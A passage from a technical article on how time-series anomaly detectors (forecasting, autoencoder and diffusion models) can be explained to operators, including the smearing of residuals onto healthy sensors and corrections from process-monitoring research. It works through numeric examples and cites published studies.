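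SMAP's engineers began a pilot in October 2017 and later expanded it to more than 700 channels. The pilot found several confirmed anomalies, but false alarms were a major obstacle to wider use, and even a couple could put the engineers off. False alarms evidently still took too much effort to tolerate, even when the engineers knew which channel had triggered the alert.

### Forecasters since 2018

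Later forecasting detectors tried to include the relations between sensors while keeping the ability to trace an alert. In *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Deng and Hooi, 2021), the network learns a graph, a map of which sensors are related, and predicts each sensor's reading from its own recent readings and those of its neighbours. For a water treatment plant with 51 sensors, each sensor had 15 neighbours.

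Deng and Hooi chose forecasting because they wanted users to see which sensors were deviating and in what way. Their detector, GDN, takes each sensor's absolute forecast error, subtracts that sensor's median error and divides by the spread of its errors. The largest result becomes the score for that moment. Deng and Hooi preferred the maximum to an average because an anomaly may affect only a few sensors, or just one.

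More recently, researchers have tried large forecasting networks that are already trained on time series from many fields and need no training on the plant's own data. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes how to use several of them as detectors. TimesFM was trained on roughly 100 billion data points. Chronos converts readings into a fixed vocabulary of symbols and uses a language model to predict the next ones. MOMENT was trained to fill in hidden stretches of a series, so it reconstructs readings instead of forecasting them. In each case, the residual gives the anomaly score.

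Some of these models also predict a range. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) computes an anomaly score from the range Chronos predicts. Chronos estimates several quantiles of the next reading, such as the value the reading should stay below 90% of the time. If that value is 50 and the reading is 60, the penalty is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the reading is 40, the penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The score averages these penalties over all the quantiles, sensors and predicted time steps.

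The results so far are poor. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026) applied TimesFM to each sensor of the same water treatment plant and added up the errors. The total spiked when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but fell to almost zero in between. Once the last 100 readings all came from the anomaly, TimesFM correctly predicted that the same pattern would continue. The F1 score was close to zero, even though they had picked the threshold that worked best on the test data.

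An operator who opened the dashboard 20 minutes after such an alert might find the score back to normal and the fault still there. Uray and colleagues think the spikes could help detect changes, and that the sensor with the sharpest spike might point to the origin of a fault, but they haven't tested the second idea. They used an early version of TimesFM and only one dataset.

Hermary and colleagues got similar results with other models. On data from the water plant, Chronos had an AUC of about 0.27 and MOMENT about 0.25. Both are well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means the models tended to give normal windows higher scores than anomalous ones. On server data, both did better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.65. Hermary and colleagues argue that the more capable a model is, the more likely it is to predict or rebuild anomalies as well as normal data. That fits what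 Uray and colleagues saw, but the three sizes of MOMENT performed almost equally well on each dataset, so the comparison doesn't show that a larger model is worse.

*Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) tries to improve how well ten pretrained models detect anomalies, including some that combine forecasting and reconstruction errors. According to *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025), the newer Chronos-2 can forecast several related series together, which would at least let one sensor's readings inform the prediction for another.

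### What the averaging hides

Suppose a detector averages the pump's squared residuals for flow, pressure and motor temperature at each moment. Squared residuals of (9, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 3) both give a score of 3, so nobody can tell from the score which has occurred. In the first case, only the flow reading is far off, so a technician might start with the flow meter. In the second, all three readings are moderately off, which suggests a change in the whole pump, such as its speed.

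Squaring also removes the sign of the error, so a clogged strainer that makes flow too low can produce the same number as a burst pipe that makes flow too high.

Using the maximum, as GDN does, separates the first two cases but fails to separate some others. The table leaves out GDN's rescaling to keep the numbers simple.

| Residuals for flow, pressure and temperature | Mean of the squares | Largest residual |
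| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.73, 1.73, 1.73 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 |

Boggia and colleagues also consider giving each sensor its own threshold and raising an alert if any sensor's error exceeds its threshold. Every alert then identifies a sensor, but the false alarms add up. If each of 50 sensors had a false alarm rate of 0.05% and their errors were independent, about 2.5% of normal minutes would trigger an alert.

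Averaging over time causes a different problem, which is that the score doesn't show when the large residuals occurred. Suppose the pump's 30-minute window normally scores 0.1 and the threshold is 0.8. Starting at 10:00, a fault adds 9 to the squared residual for flow every minute. The window contains 90 residuals, so each faulty minute raises the score by 9/90 = 0.1. The score passes the threshold at 10:07, when it reaches 0.9. A single reading with a squared residual of 72 at any point in the last half hour would also have raised the score to 0.9.

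The score also recovers slowly. If the fault lasts long enough to fill the window, the score climbs to 3.1. After the repair it falls by 0.1 a minute, so the alert stays on for more than 20 minutes while the pump runs normally.

In the refrigeration system, the labels that Holly and colleagues generated from limits on individual sensors marked the anomaly earlier than the autoencoder did. Averaging over 37 series may partly explain the autoencoder's delay, but a threshold that was too high would have had the same effect.

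An engineer might hope to find better reasons inside the network, in the code, since the decoder rebuilds everything from it. But none of the 185 numbers in the refrigeration detector's code stands for a compressor or a valve. For a linear autoencoder, the algebra in Bouman and Heskes shows why. A fully trained encoder multiplies the window x by VC, where V contains the main directions in which the data vary and C can be any invertible matrix. The decoder then multiplies by C⁻¹Vᵀ, which gives

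x̂ = x V C C⁻¹ Vᵀ = x V Vᵀ

C cancels out, so it doesn't affect the rebuilt readings or the error, and training doesn't favour one C over another. Two detectors could produce identical residuals from codes that mix the same information in different ways. Nonlinear networks generally have even more freedom in how they encode that information.

### Are the residuals already an explanation?

The software can keep the residuals after averaging them. A reconstruction or forecasting detector therefore provides, without any extra method, a residual for each sensor at each moment and an "expected" curve to draw next to the actual one. The Boxberg dashboard used both. With a variational autoencoder or a quantile forecast, the display could also show how much variation is normal.

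When the score is an MSE, each sensor's share of it can be calculated exactly. Holly and colleagues average the squared residuals for each series, then average the results to get the total score. In one anomaly, a single sensor accounted for 49% of the error and the next largest share was 12%. The software then looked up the sensors in a table that linked each one to a component and a type of failure. This lookup came closest to a diagnosis, but it relied on a table written by three maintenance experts, and someone has to write a new table for each kind of component.

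Researchers disagree about whether the residuals count as an explanation. Stanzione and colleagues describe forecasting and reconstruction methods as "inherently explainable", but also mention concerns about the "black-box nature" of deep learning. Holly and colleagues write that autoencoders and similar unsupervised methods can't locate faults, but use an autoencoder's residuals to locate one. Deng and Hooi call GDN explainable. Su and colleagues say they can interpret the anomalies OmniAnomaly detects by using the probability of each sensor's readings, with an accuracy of up to 0.89.

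Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the detector. Computing an MSE from the residuals is simple enough for anyone to check, but a neural network uses all its weights to compute the expected curve from the readings, and nobody can follow that calculation in the same way. An operator can learn that flow made up 60% of the score because it was well below the expected value, but not why the network produced that value.

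The residuals are also less independent than they look in a bar chart. The expected value for one sensor depends on the readings of others, so a healthy sensor can have the largest error. In Deng and Hooi's case study, an attacker falsified a flow sensor's readings, but the status of a related valve ranked highest.

Stanzione and colleagues tested how well the residuals rank the affected metrics in their storage cluster. OmniAnomaly and a forecasting network were among the better detectors, but their rankings were hardly distinguishable from random ones. Stanzione and colleagues conclude that the scoring mechanisms are "not natively designed for feature attribution", which is hard to reconcile with calling them inherently explainable. The 0.89 that Su and colleagues reported came from different data and a different measure, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

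Even if it only has to explain the score, a ranking of residuals works better for some detectors than for others. With an MSE, every sensor in the ranking contributes to the score. GDN takes the maximum instead, so its score would be the same even if every sensor below the top one were normal. USAD rebuilds every reading in two versions, so a dashboard would have to choose which one to draw as the expected curve. Diffusion detectors, which rebuild a window through many small steps, raise the same difficulty.

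## How do diffusion detectors work, and are they harder to explain?

Diffusion models are best known for generating images, which they do by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Most diffusion detectors rebuild a window of sensor readings from noise in much the same way, then score the difference between the rebuilt and actual readings. This gives a residual for each sensor at each moment, as an autoencoder does, but the calculation is longer and usually involves randomness.

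### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, the software takes a window of normal readings, X₀, and adds noise to it in steps. Step k turns Xₖ₋₁ into

Xₖ = √(1 − βₖ) Xₖ₋₁ + √βₖ ε

where βₖ is a small number that sets how much noise the step adds. ε is a random draw for each reading, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose one of the pump's flow readings, after rescaling, is 2.0. If βₖ is 0.02 and the draw is 0.5, the reading becomes 0.99 × 2.0 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 2.05. The first factor shrinks the reading slightly, which keeps the values from spreading out as the noise builds up. After enough steps, hardly anything of the original window is left.

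The software doesn't have to run these steps one by one. Boudaghi, Nemati and Zare (2026), in *FirstDiff*, give the standard shortcut:

Xₖ = √ᾱₖ X₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) ε

where ᾱₖ is the product of (1 − β) over the first k steps. The network receives the noisy window and the step number, and has to guess the noise. Training minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(Xₖ, k)‖²

over many windows, steps and draws. Here ε_θ is the network's guess, so the formula is the squared error of that guess.

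Guessing the noise amounts to guessing the clean reading. If ᾱₖ is 0.25 and the noise draw is 1.0, the flow reading of 2.0 becomes 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.87 × 1.0 = 1.87. Subtracting 0.87 times the guessed noise and dividing by 0.5 gives 2.0 if the guess is correct, and about 1.65 if the guess is 1.2.

To rebuild a window, the software starts from a noisy version and works backwards. At each step it subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts and rescales the result. It also adds a little new noise, z, of size σₖ, except in the last step:

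Xₖ₋₁ = (Xₖ − βₖ ε_θ(Xₖ, k) / √(1 − ᾱₖ)) / √(1 − βₖ) + σₖ z

Because the network has trained only on normal windows, each denoising step should make the window look more normal. Too little starting noise leaves the anomaly in place, so the residual stays small, while too much also erases normal details, and the network has to generate new ones.

### Filling in the gaps

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *IMDIFFUSION* what they believe was the first diffusion detector for multivariate time series. ImDiffusion divides a window of 100 readings per sensor into ten stretches, hides every other one and fills in the gaps. The hidden stretches start as pure noise, and the network denoises them in 50 steps, guided by the visible stretches on either side. A second pass hides the other five stretches, so every reading gets a filled-in value. The detector uses the squared difference between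 the filled-in and actual values as its anomaly signal.

To fill a gap, ImDiffusion gives the network only the noise it has added to the neighbouring readings, not the readings themselves. If the network had those readings and they were part of an anomaly, it might continue the anomaly into the gap, and the error would be small. Chen and colleagues found that withholding the readings made the filled-in values less accurate overall but widened the difference in error between normal and anomalous data. Average F1 rose from 0.907 to 0.928. Detection improved, but the less accurate values may be less useful to an operator who wants to compare the actual readings with an accurate picture of normal.

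ImDiffusion also uses results from before the final denoising step. It takes the partly denoised series from ten of the last 30 steps and compares each with the actual readings. At the final step, it flags the moments with the largest errors, say the top 2%. A step with twice as much total error would then flag only the top 1%. A moment counts as anomalous if more than a set number of steps flag it. In one example from server data, the final step flagged a normal stretch along with the real anomaly, but too few other steps flagged the normal stretch, so the vote removed the false alarm. Across six datasets, voting raised F1 only from 0.921 to 0.928, but it cut the average delay before detection from 121 readings to 104.

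Microsoft used ImDiffusion to monitor delays in its email delivery system, which consists of more than 600 small services in 100 data centres. Over four months, ImDiffusion's F1 score was 11.4% higher than that of the older deep-learning detector it replaced. Precision was 9.0% higher, recall was 12.7% higher, and the detection delay was 30.2% shorter.

Chen and colleagues published only these relative figures, for confidentiality reasons. An 11.4% gain could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.56 or from 0.80 to 0.89, and engineers would still have very different numbers of false alarms to check in the two cases. They report that Microsoft detected incidents sooner, but not whether engineers found the causes sooner.

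Other researchers have had weaker results with ImDiffusion on public data. On SMD, a collection of records from 28 servers, Chen and colleagues report an F1 of 0.949, while Boudaghi and colleagues got 0.818. *Selective Denoising Diffusion Model for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Obata, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses VUS-PR, a measure that covers all possible thresholds. On SMD, ImDiffusion scored 0.341, below the 0.435 scored by an autoencoder that removes noise in a single pass. So an operator who accepts a more complicated detector may not get a more accurate one.

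### Three runs, two rankings

Most diffusion detectors draw new noise on every run, so their residuals for the same window change from run to run, while a trained ordinary autoencoder's stay the same. In an invented example, the pump's flow and pressure both read −2.0, on a scale where 0 is the average, and a diffusion detector rebuilds the window three times.

| Draw | Rebuilt flow | Rebuilt pressure | Flow residual | Pressure residual | Mean of the squares | Ranked first |
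| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −2.3 | −1.9 | 4.45 | Flow |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 | 4.50 | Pressure |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −2.1 | −2.0 | 4.21 | Flow |

With a threshold of 3, all three runs raise the alert, and the score barely changes. But the top-ranked sensor depends on the draw, so a technician might go to a different part of the pump after each run. The average residual is −2.07 for flow and −2.10 for pressure, so averaging ranks pressure first even though flow ranked first in two of the three draws. The two sensors are effectively tied, which can't be seen from a single run.

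A detector can detect anomalies consistently and still have this problem. Over six independent runs, ImDiffusion's F1 had an average standard deviation of only 0.008, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. They don't report how often the order of the sensors changed between runs.

Using the same random draw every time would make the ranking repeatable but no less arbitrary. A better solution is to leave out the noise when the detector is in use. AnomalyFilter, proposed by Obata and colleagues, adds noise to a random selection of readings during training so that the network learns to leave the others unchanged. When it checks a window, it adds no noise at the start or during denoising, so the same window always gives the same residuals.

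Obata and colleagues did this to improve accuracy and didn't test explanations. Performance improved as they reduced the noise during detection and was best with none. On SMD, AnomalyFilter reached a VUS-PR of 0.477, compared with 0.337 for an ordinary diffusion model with the same architecture. Randomness therefore seems to be an avoidable obstacle, at least for detectors that start from the actual readings. ImDiffusion would need a different fix, because it fills in hidden stretches starting from pure noise.

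### Which residual explains a vote?

When ten steps vote on a moment, each sensor has ten residuals, and no single one determines the alert. If a dashboard shows only the final step, the obvious choice because the series is cleanest there, the operator may see an alert with no visible reason for it. This can happen when the other nine steps vote for the alert but the final step doesn't, because its "expected" curve runs close to the actual readings.

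Adding up each sensor's errors over the ten steps would avoid that, but the earlier steps would dominate the total because the remaining noise makes their errors larger. Counting only the steps that voted for the alert is closer to how the detector works. Even then, each vote depends on how the moment's error ranks against the errors at other moments, which a bar chart of sensors doesn't show.

Chen and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that the intermediate outputs can "uncover the step-by-step reasoning" of the detector. These outputs do show when the filled-in series settled and which steps gave conflicting results, which could help an engineer tune the detector. But as with an autoencoder, an operator still can't see why the network predicted a flow of 0.3 and not −2.0.

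### Tracing a score back through the steps

One could instead ask which readings influenced the score. A common approach is to replace one sensor's readings with normal ones, run the detector again and see how much the score falls. Doing this for many combinations of sensors can take hundreds or thousands of runs, and diffusion detectors are slow. When Boudaghi and colleagues timed several on the same graphics card, ImDiffusion took about 205 milliseconds per window and two others took 268 and 373. At 205 milliseconds each, 1,000 consecutive runs would take almost three and a half minutes.

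That estimate may be too high, since a graphics card can process many windows at once, and the timings cover only detection. If each run draws new noise, the score may change even when the replaced sensor is irrelevant, so the software has to reuse the same noise or average over many draws. Methods that trace influence backwards through the network avoid the repeated runs, but they must go through every denoising step, of which ImDiffusion has 50.

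Boudaghi and colleagues' detector, FirstDiff, skips almost all these steps. It adds noise to the window, has the network predict that noise once, and checks whether the prediction looks like those for normal windows. This takes about 1.2 milliseconds. Its F1 averaged 92.9% over five datasets, compared with 88.3% when the same network rebuilt the whole window.

A thousand runs would now take just over a second, but FirstDiff never produces a rebuilt series. There is no expected curve to draw, and the score measures something about predicted noise, which means little to a technician. The score is also hard to divide among the sensors. FirstDiff uses the Mahalanobis distance,

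d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where z is the predicted noise for all sensors at one moment, μ is its normal average, and Σ describes how the sensors' values normally vary together. Suppose there are two sensors, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1 above average, d is about 1.0. If one is 1 above and the other 1 below, d is about 4.5. Each sensor has moved just as far in both cases, so the extra distance comes from the combination and doesn't belong to either sensor.

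The software could run FirstDiff on every window and rebuild the series, which takes about 100 milliseconds, only after an alert. The operator would get a curve to look at, but it wouldn't faithfully explain the alert, because the residuals it shows played no part in the decision. Boudaghi and colleagues found that FirstDiff and the residuals sometimes catch different anomalies, so the curve could look normal even when FirstDiff raises an alert.

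### What normal would have looked like

But random draws also have an advantage. In the table above, the rebuilt flow ranged from −0.2 to 0.3 and the rebuilt pressure from −0.1 to 0.4, while both actual readings were −2.0. Which sensor looks worse varies between draws, but both readings are far below normal in every draw. A display with 50 draws could show a band of plausible values for each sensor and how far outside it the reading fell. That would tell the operator more than a ranking and make near-ties obvious.

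Each draw also covers all the sensors together, so an operator could see that low flow and low pressure never occur together in the rebuilt windows. Separate bands for each sensor would not show this. The bands may have the wrong width, because they show how much the model's output varies. If the output varies too little, harmless readings would look suspicious.

An operator can also compare the original series with a single denoised version. *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series (2022)* describes this kind of explanation as the closest normal behaviour according to the model. The comparison is useful only if the denoised series is accurate where nothing is wrong. Obata and colleagues measured this by comparing reconstruction error in normal and anomalous stretches. On one collection of series, ImDiffusion's error was only 1.9 times as large in anomalous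 stretches as in normal ones, while AnomalyFilter's was 13.9 times as large. In their example plot, ImDiffusion removed the anomaly but also missed normal peaks. An operator would see gaps at those peaks as well as at the anomaly, and have trouble telling which one mattered. *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* similarly says that forecasts from neural networks may count as explanations only if they make intuitive sense to the people using them.

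Ji, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *AR-Pro*, go further and use a diffusion model only to explain alerts that another detector has raised. The software first marks the readings with high individual scores as anomalous. It then generates a "repaired" window from noise. At each step, it pushes the marked readings towards a lower anomaly score and resets the others to noisy copies of the actual readings. The aim is a window with four properties:

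- its total score is lower
- the unmarked readings stay close to the originals
- the score of the marked part improves
- the score of the unmarked part doesn't get much worse.

The team tested this on data from two water systems and an industrial control testbed, with 51 to 127 sensors. On average, 95.3% of the repaired windows passed as normal, compared with 2.7% when the diffusion model was not guided towards a lower anomaly score. The detector still flagged nearly all of the plain denoised series as anomalous, so such a series may not be a reliable picture of normal behaviour.

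The first figure is less impressive than it looks because the method lowers the same detector score that the test checks. With one of the two detectors, the repairs also changed the supposedly normal readings more than plain diffusion did on all three datasets. A repair took a median of 12.5 seconds, which is too slow to run on every window but fast enough for an operator who would otherwise spend 15 minutes on an alert.

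AR-Pro needs a detector whose score is a sum of scores for individual readings, plus at most one general term. A mean squared error qualifies, but ImDiffusion's vote and FirstDiff's distance don't. So AR-Pro uses diffusion to explain simpler detectors, but can't easily explain the more complicated diffusion detectors. It also depends on the detector marking the right readings. In an attack like the one Deng and Hooi studied, a detector might mark only the valve, and AR-Pro would then keep the false flow reading and "repair" the valve reading to match it.

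*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* retrieves real normal states that resemble the situation in which the anomaly occurred, and compares the anomaly with those instead of with generated readings. It reports better identification of root causes on water-treatment data and one other dataset. A real past window can still be a poor match, but its readings did occur in the plant.

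### Tests against known faults

None of the four diffusion papers, on ImDiffusion, AnomalyFilter, FirstDiff and AR-Pro, tests whether its method identifies the sensor at fault. The papers on the two 2026 detectors don't evaluate explanations at all. AR-Pro evaluates them in detail, but only against the detector's scores, even though one of its datasets records attacks on a water treatment plant where researchers know which sensor the attacker manipulated.

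Zhong and colleagues complain that research on anomaly detection concentrates on accuracy at the expense of transparency, and want benchmarks to link each anomaly to its root cause. Missing labels are part of the problem, although SMD does label the metrics involved in each anomaly. Two detectors that don't use diffusion have used these labels. *M²AD (2025)* reports that its top-ranked sensor was correct for 81% of the anomalies it detected.

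*Moon (2025)* uses a stricter test. If an anomaly involves four metrics, for example, it checks how many of them rank in the top four. On average, 53% of an anomaly's metrics ranked high enough. Chen et al., Obata et al. and Boudaghi et al. all measured detection on SMD, so they could have run the same kind of test on their sensor rankings.

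## Why can the sensor with the largest error be the wrong one?

Ranking sensors by raw error can put a healthy sensor first even when the detector is deterministic and works as designed. In an effect process engineers call smearing, a fault in one sensor changes the values the model reconstructs for the others, so their residuals grow even though their readings are correct.

Researchers still use raw errors to identify causes. The detector in *Causal Disentanglement Learning for Accurate Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) combines each sensor's forecasting and reconstruction errors into a "root cause score". It uses the average of these scores to determine whether to raise an alert, then lists the sensors with the highest scores as the root causes.

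### Three sensors and one fault

Suppose three sensors normally rise and fall together, on a scale where each averages 0. When the load on the system changes, sensor 1 moves by 0.8, sensor 2 by 0.5 and sensor 3 by 0.332, or all three move by the same multiple of these amounts. These amounts form a vector of length 1, v = (0.8, 0.5, 0.332). This vector is the first principal component of the data, the direction in which the readings vary most.

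A linear autoencoder has to compress the three readings into a single number, c. As Bouman and Heskes explain, a fully trained one does this by projecting the data onto the principal component:

c = 0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.332x₃

The rebuilt readings are then 0.8c, 0.5c and 0.332c. Normal readings such as (1.6, 1.0, 0.664) give c = 2 and come back unchanged.

Now suppose the load is average, so all three sensors should read 0, but sensor 1 has a fault and reads 1. The code is 0.8, and the autoencoder produces the following values.

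| Sensor | Actual | Rebuilt | Residual | Squared residual | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (faulty) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.130 | 36% |
| 2 (healthy) | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.160 | 44% |
| 3 (healthy) | 0 | 0.265 | −0.265 | 0.070 | 20% |

Sensor 2 ranks first, although nothing is wrong with it.

In general, a fault of size f on sensor j leaves that sensor with a residual of f(1 − vⱼ²) and gives every healthy sensor i a residual of −f·vⱼ·vᵢ. Since f multiplies every residual, a larger fault raises the score without changing how the sensors rank by error. Even if sensor 1 read 100, sensor 2 would still have the largest error.

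Faults on the other two sensors produce the right ranking. If sensor 2 reads 1 when it should read 0, its residual is 0.75 and the next largest is −0.40. Faults on sensor 1 are ranked wrongly because it has the most weight in the code, so the rebuilt readings move a long way towards whatever it reports. This also makes its faults the hardest of the three to detect. The total squared error is f²(1 − vⱼ²), so a fault of 1 gives 0.36 on sensor 1 and 0.89 on sensor 3.

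The autoencoder's estimate does have some basis, though. Suppose the load had risen, so that the correct readings were (1, 0.625, 0.415), but sensors 2 and 3 were both stuck at 0. The detector would receive the same three numbers, (1, 0, 0). Blaming sensor 1 therefore requires assuming that one broken sensor is more likely than two. That assumption is usually reasonable, but ranking sensors by raw error doesn't use it.

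### The "expected" value can be wrong too

Sensor 2's reading of 0 was correct, but the fault in sensor 1 had pulled sensor 2's expected value up to 0.40. An operator comparing the two values on a dashboard like the one at Boxberg would probably conclude that sensor 2 was reading low.

Meanwhile, the faulty sensor's error looks too small. Its expected value is 0.64, so it appears to be 0.36 too high when it is actually 1 too high. All this happens even though the autoencoder has learned the normal relation between the sensors perfectly.

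### Corrections from process monitoring

Chemical engineers knew about smearing long before most of the neural detectors described here existed. They have used principal component analysis to monitor plants since the early 1990s, with "contribution plots" that, much like Boxberg's ring chart, show how much each sensor adds to the score.

Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, reported the problem using three closely related measurements: the temperatures of a heating jacket and a heating coil, and the supply pressure. They built a model from 45 normal batches of an industrial process, then created an artificial batch in which the jacket temperature and the pressure jumped halfway through. The coil temperature had large residuals in this batch, even though it stayed exactly on its average course.

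The errors had also spread over time. Residuals appeared in the first half of the batch, when all three measurements were still on target, because the model had compressed the whole batch into two numbers. Westerhuis and colleagues largely fixed this by calculating each moment's residuals from only the data available by then. They found no such fix for the spread between sensors, and warned that residuals calculated after the first large ones can't be trusted. An autoencoder that compresses a 30-minute window could spread errors over time in the same way, which would make it harder to see when a fault began.

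A partial solution came from Alcala and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, which they presented in 2008. For each sensor, their method calculates how much the total squared error would fall if someone could change that sensor's reading to whatever value suited the model best. In the three-sensor example:

- Changing sensor 1 from 1 to 0 removes the whole error of 0.36.
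- Changing sensor 2 from 0 to 0.53 reduces the error by 0.21.
- Changing sensor 3 from 0 to 0.30 reduces it by 0.08.

Sensor 1 now correctly ranks first. For this model, the calculation amounts to dividing each squared residual by 1 − vᵢ², so the software doesn't have to search for the best values.

Alcala and Qin prove that a healthy sensor cannot rank above the faulty one if there is only one fault and every other reading is exactly average. This is because undoing the real fault reduces the error to zero, and no other change can lower it further.

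But another change might reduce the error by just as much. Alcala and Qin describe a three-sensor model that keeps two components, leaving out one direction. If that direction is (0.8, 0.5, 0.332), the sensors' shares of the raw squared error are 64%, 25% and 11% whichever sensor has failed, so sensor 1 always appears to be the faulty one. With the corrected method, all three sensors tie. That is consistent with the theorem and better than a wrong answer, but a technician still doesn't know which sensor to check.

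Real readings are never exactly average, so Alcala and Qin also simulated 2,000 faults of random size on six noisy sensors. Among the faults that the squared error detected, the faulty sensor came first in the raw ranking in 78.3% of cases and in the corrected ranking in 90.9%.

Their paper also points out that raw errors are uneven even when nothing is wrong. A sensor that the model always rebuilds poorly can outrank a faulty one unless the fault is large. Westerhuis and colleagues had already proposed comparing each sensor's error with its usual range, and GDN, the graph-based forecaster, rescales its errors in a similar way. Such rescaling may also reduce the harm from smearing. If all the sensors in the example had independent noise of the same size, the normal variance of each residual would be proportional to 1 − vᵢ². Dividing by that variance would therefore rank the sensors in the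 same order as Alcala and Qin's correction.

### Two faults at once

*Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, a 2013 conference paper by Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, showed that the correction doesn't remove smearing. In the example, healthy sensors 2 and 3 still receive 0.21 and 0.08. The correction guarantees only the order of the sensors, and only for a single fault.

Suppose sensors 1 and 2 both read 1 when all three should read 0. The code is now 1.3.

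| Sensor | Actual | Rebuilt | Residual | Squared residual | After the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (faulty) | 1 | 1.04 | −0.04 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 2 (faulty) | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.123 | 0.163 |
| 3 (healthy) | 0 | 0.43 | −0.43 | 0.186 | 0.209 |

The healthy sensor ranks first with or without the correction. Sensor 1 is as faulty as sensor 2, but its actual and expected values would look nearly the same on a dashboard.

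In simulations with two faulty sensors out of six, Van den Kerkhof and colleagues found that using the raw squared errors identified the faults correctly in at most 7% of cases. Alcala and Qin's method, when applied to the squared error, had been the most accurate for single faults, but it was no longer the most accurate when there were two.

The number of components also affected how accurately the models identified the faulty sensors. The simulated process had three underlying sources of variation, and models with two or four components were generally less accurate than a model with three. The size of an autoencoder's code probably has a similar effect. An engineer who picks the size that gives the best detection is also affecting, perhaps without realising it, which sensors the model identifies as faulty.

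### Checking each sensor separately

Because of these results, Van den Kerkhof and colleagues recommend using the joint model only to raise the alert, unless its components have a clear physical meaning. After an alert, the software would ignore the residuals and find the faulty sensors by measuring how far each reading is from that sensor's normal value. In the examples above, the readings (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) show directly which sensors are off.

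Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho (2017), in *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, tested this idea more widely. They simulated 100 observations of 10, 100 or 1,000 sensors, with correlations of different strengths, and altered up to three sensors at a time. For each method, they divided the average blame assigned to the altered sensors by the average blame assigned to the others.

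Checking each sensor separately usually matched or beat the other methods. The main exception was when there were as many sensors as observations and the methods were used to explain the squared error. In that case, both the raw ranking and Alcala and Qin's correction did better. A simulated yeast fermentation gave much the same results.

These tests may overstate how well the simple method works. Fuentes-García and colleagues created each anomaly by changing the readings of a few sensors and leaving the others alone, which is when looking at one sensor at a time works well. They acknowledge that their anomalies may not cover every type of failure.

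The simple method also has trouble with the anomalies that justify a joint model. If sensor 1 normally ranges from −3 to 3, a separate check of that sensor would not flag a reading of 1. This probably explains why Van den Kerkhof and colleagues found that the joint model's corrected ranking was better for small single faults.

A ranking from a separate check also doesn't reflect how the detector reached its score, because the detector raised its alert based on the residuals, which the check doesn't use. This may not matter to an operator who wants to find the broken sensor, but it would matter to an engineer trying to work out why the detector keeps raising false alarms.

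### Anomalies that leave no residual

The same arithmetic that smears residuals onto healthy sensors can also remove them from abnormal ones, as with the two flow meters on the burst pipe. If an extreme load drives the three sensors to (8, 5, 3.32), which is 10 times v, the error is zero, so the detector raises no alert and there are no residuals to rank.

A small sensor fault during the overload could make matters worse. Suppose sensor 3 also reads 0.5 too high. Its residual is now 0.44, while those of sensors 1 and 2 are −0.13 and −0.08. If this triggers an alert, sensor 3 correctly ranks first, but the operator may recalibrate it while the whole system runs at a dangerous overload.

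For this reason, process engineers usually monitor a second score, which measures how far the code is from normal. This score would be very high here, but it can't always be divided among the sensors. Fuentes-García and colleagues prove that if the model has only one component, Alcala and Qin's method gives every sensor an equal share of the score. The refrigeration detector that Holly and colleagues built uses only the reconstruction error, so it would miss an overload that its network rebuilt well.

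It is harder to say whether deep networks rebuild such readings. Bouman and Heskes prove that a minimal nonlinear network trained on pairs of equal readings does. For larger networks, they rely on experiments with autoencoders that are still small, which they trained on points scattered in a plane before mapping the error across it. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged, had low errors in regions far from all the training data. In one case, the error there was lower than in much of the region where the normal points lay.

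They think this happens because no further units switch on or off beyond the edge of the training data, so the network behaves like a linear one there. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, mostly avoided the problem far from the data. But when the normal points formed two clusters, the error was low in a band between them.

Bouman and Heskes also tested autoencoders on images of handwritten digits. They trained one on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched its codes for an image that it would rebuild well. They found one that looked like none of the three digits and had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal image was 8.47. For a network trained on 0 and 1, the figures were 0.022 and 1.61.

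Bouman and Heskes deliberately searched for these images, so their results show that such failures exist, but not how often a real fault would cause one. The problem appeared only in some runs, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting point. Sometimes a region of low error disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next, so an engineer can't assume that a network is safe because an earlier version was. They recommend searching a trained network for such regions before relying on it.

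### Faults that really do spread

A healthy sensor can also have a large residual because the fault has changed what the sensor measures. When a strainer clogs at the pump's inlet, the flow falls, and a tank further down the line may start to empty. The tank's level sensor is working properly, and its residual reflects a real change in the level. This physical spread would happen even without a detector.

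In one of the simulated cases that Westerhuis and colleagues examined, a reactor was making synthetic rubber, with nine measurements of flows, temperatures and the progress of the reaction. Halfway through the batch, an impurity entered with one of the ingredients and slowed the reaction, but no sensor measured impurities.

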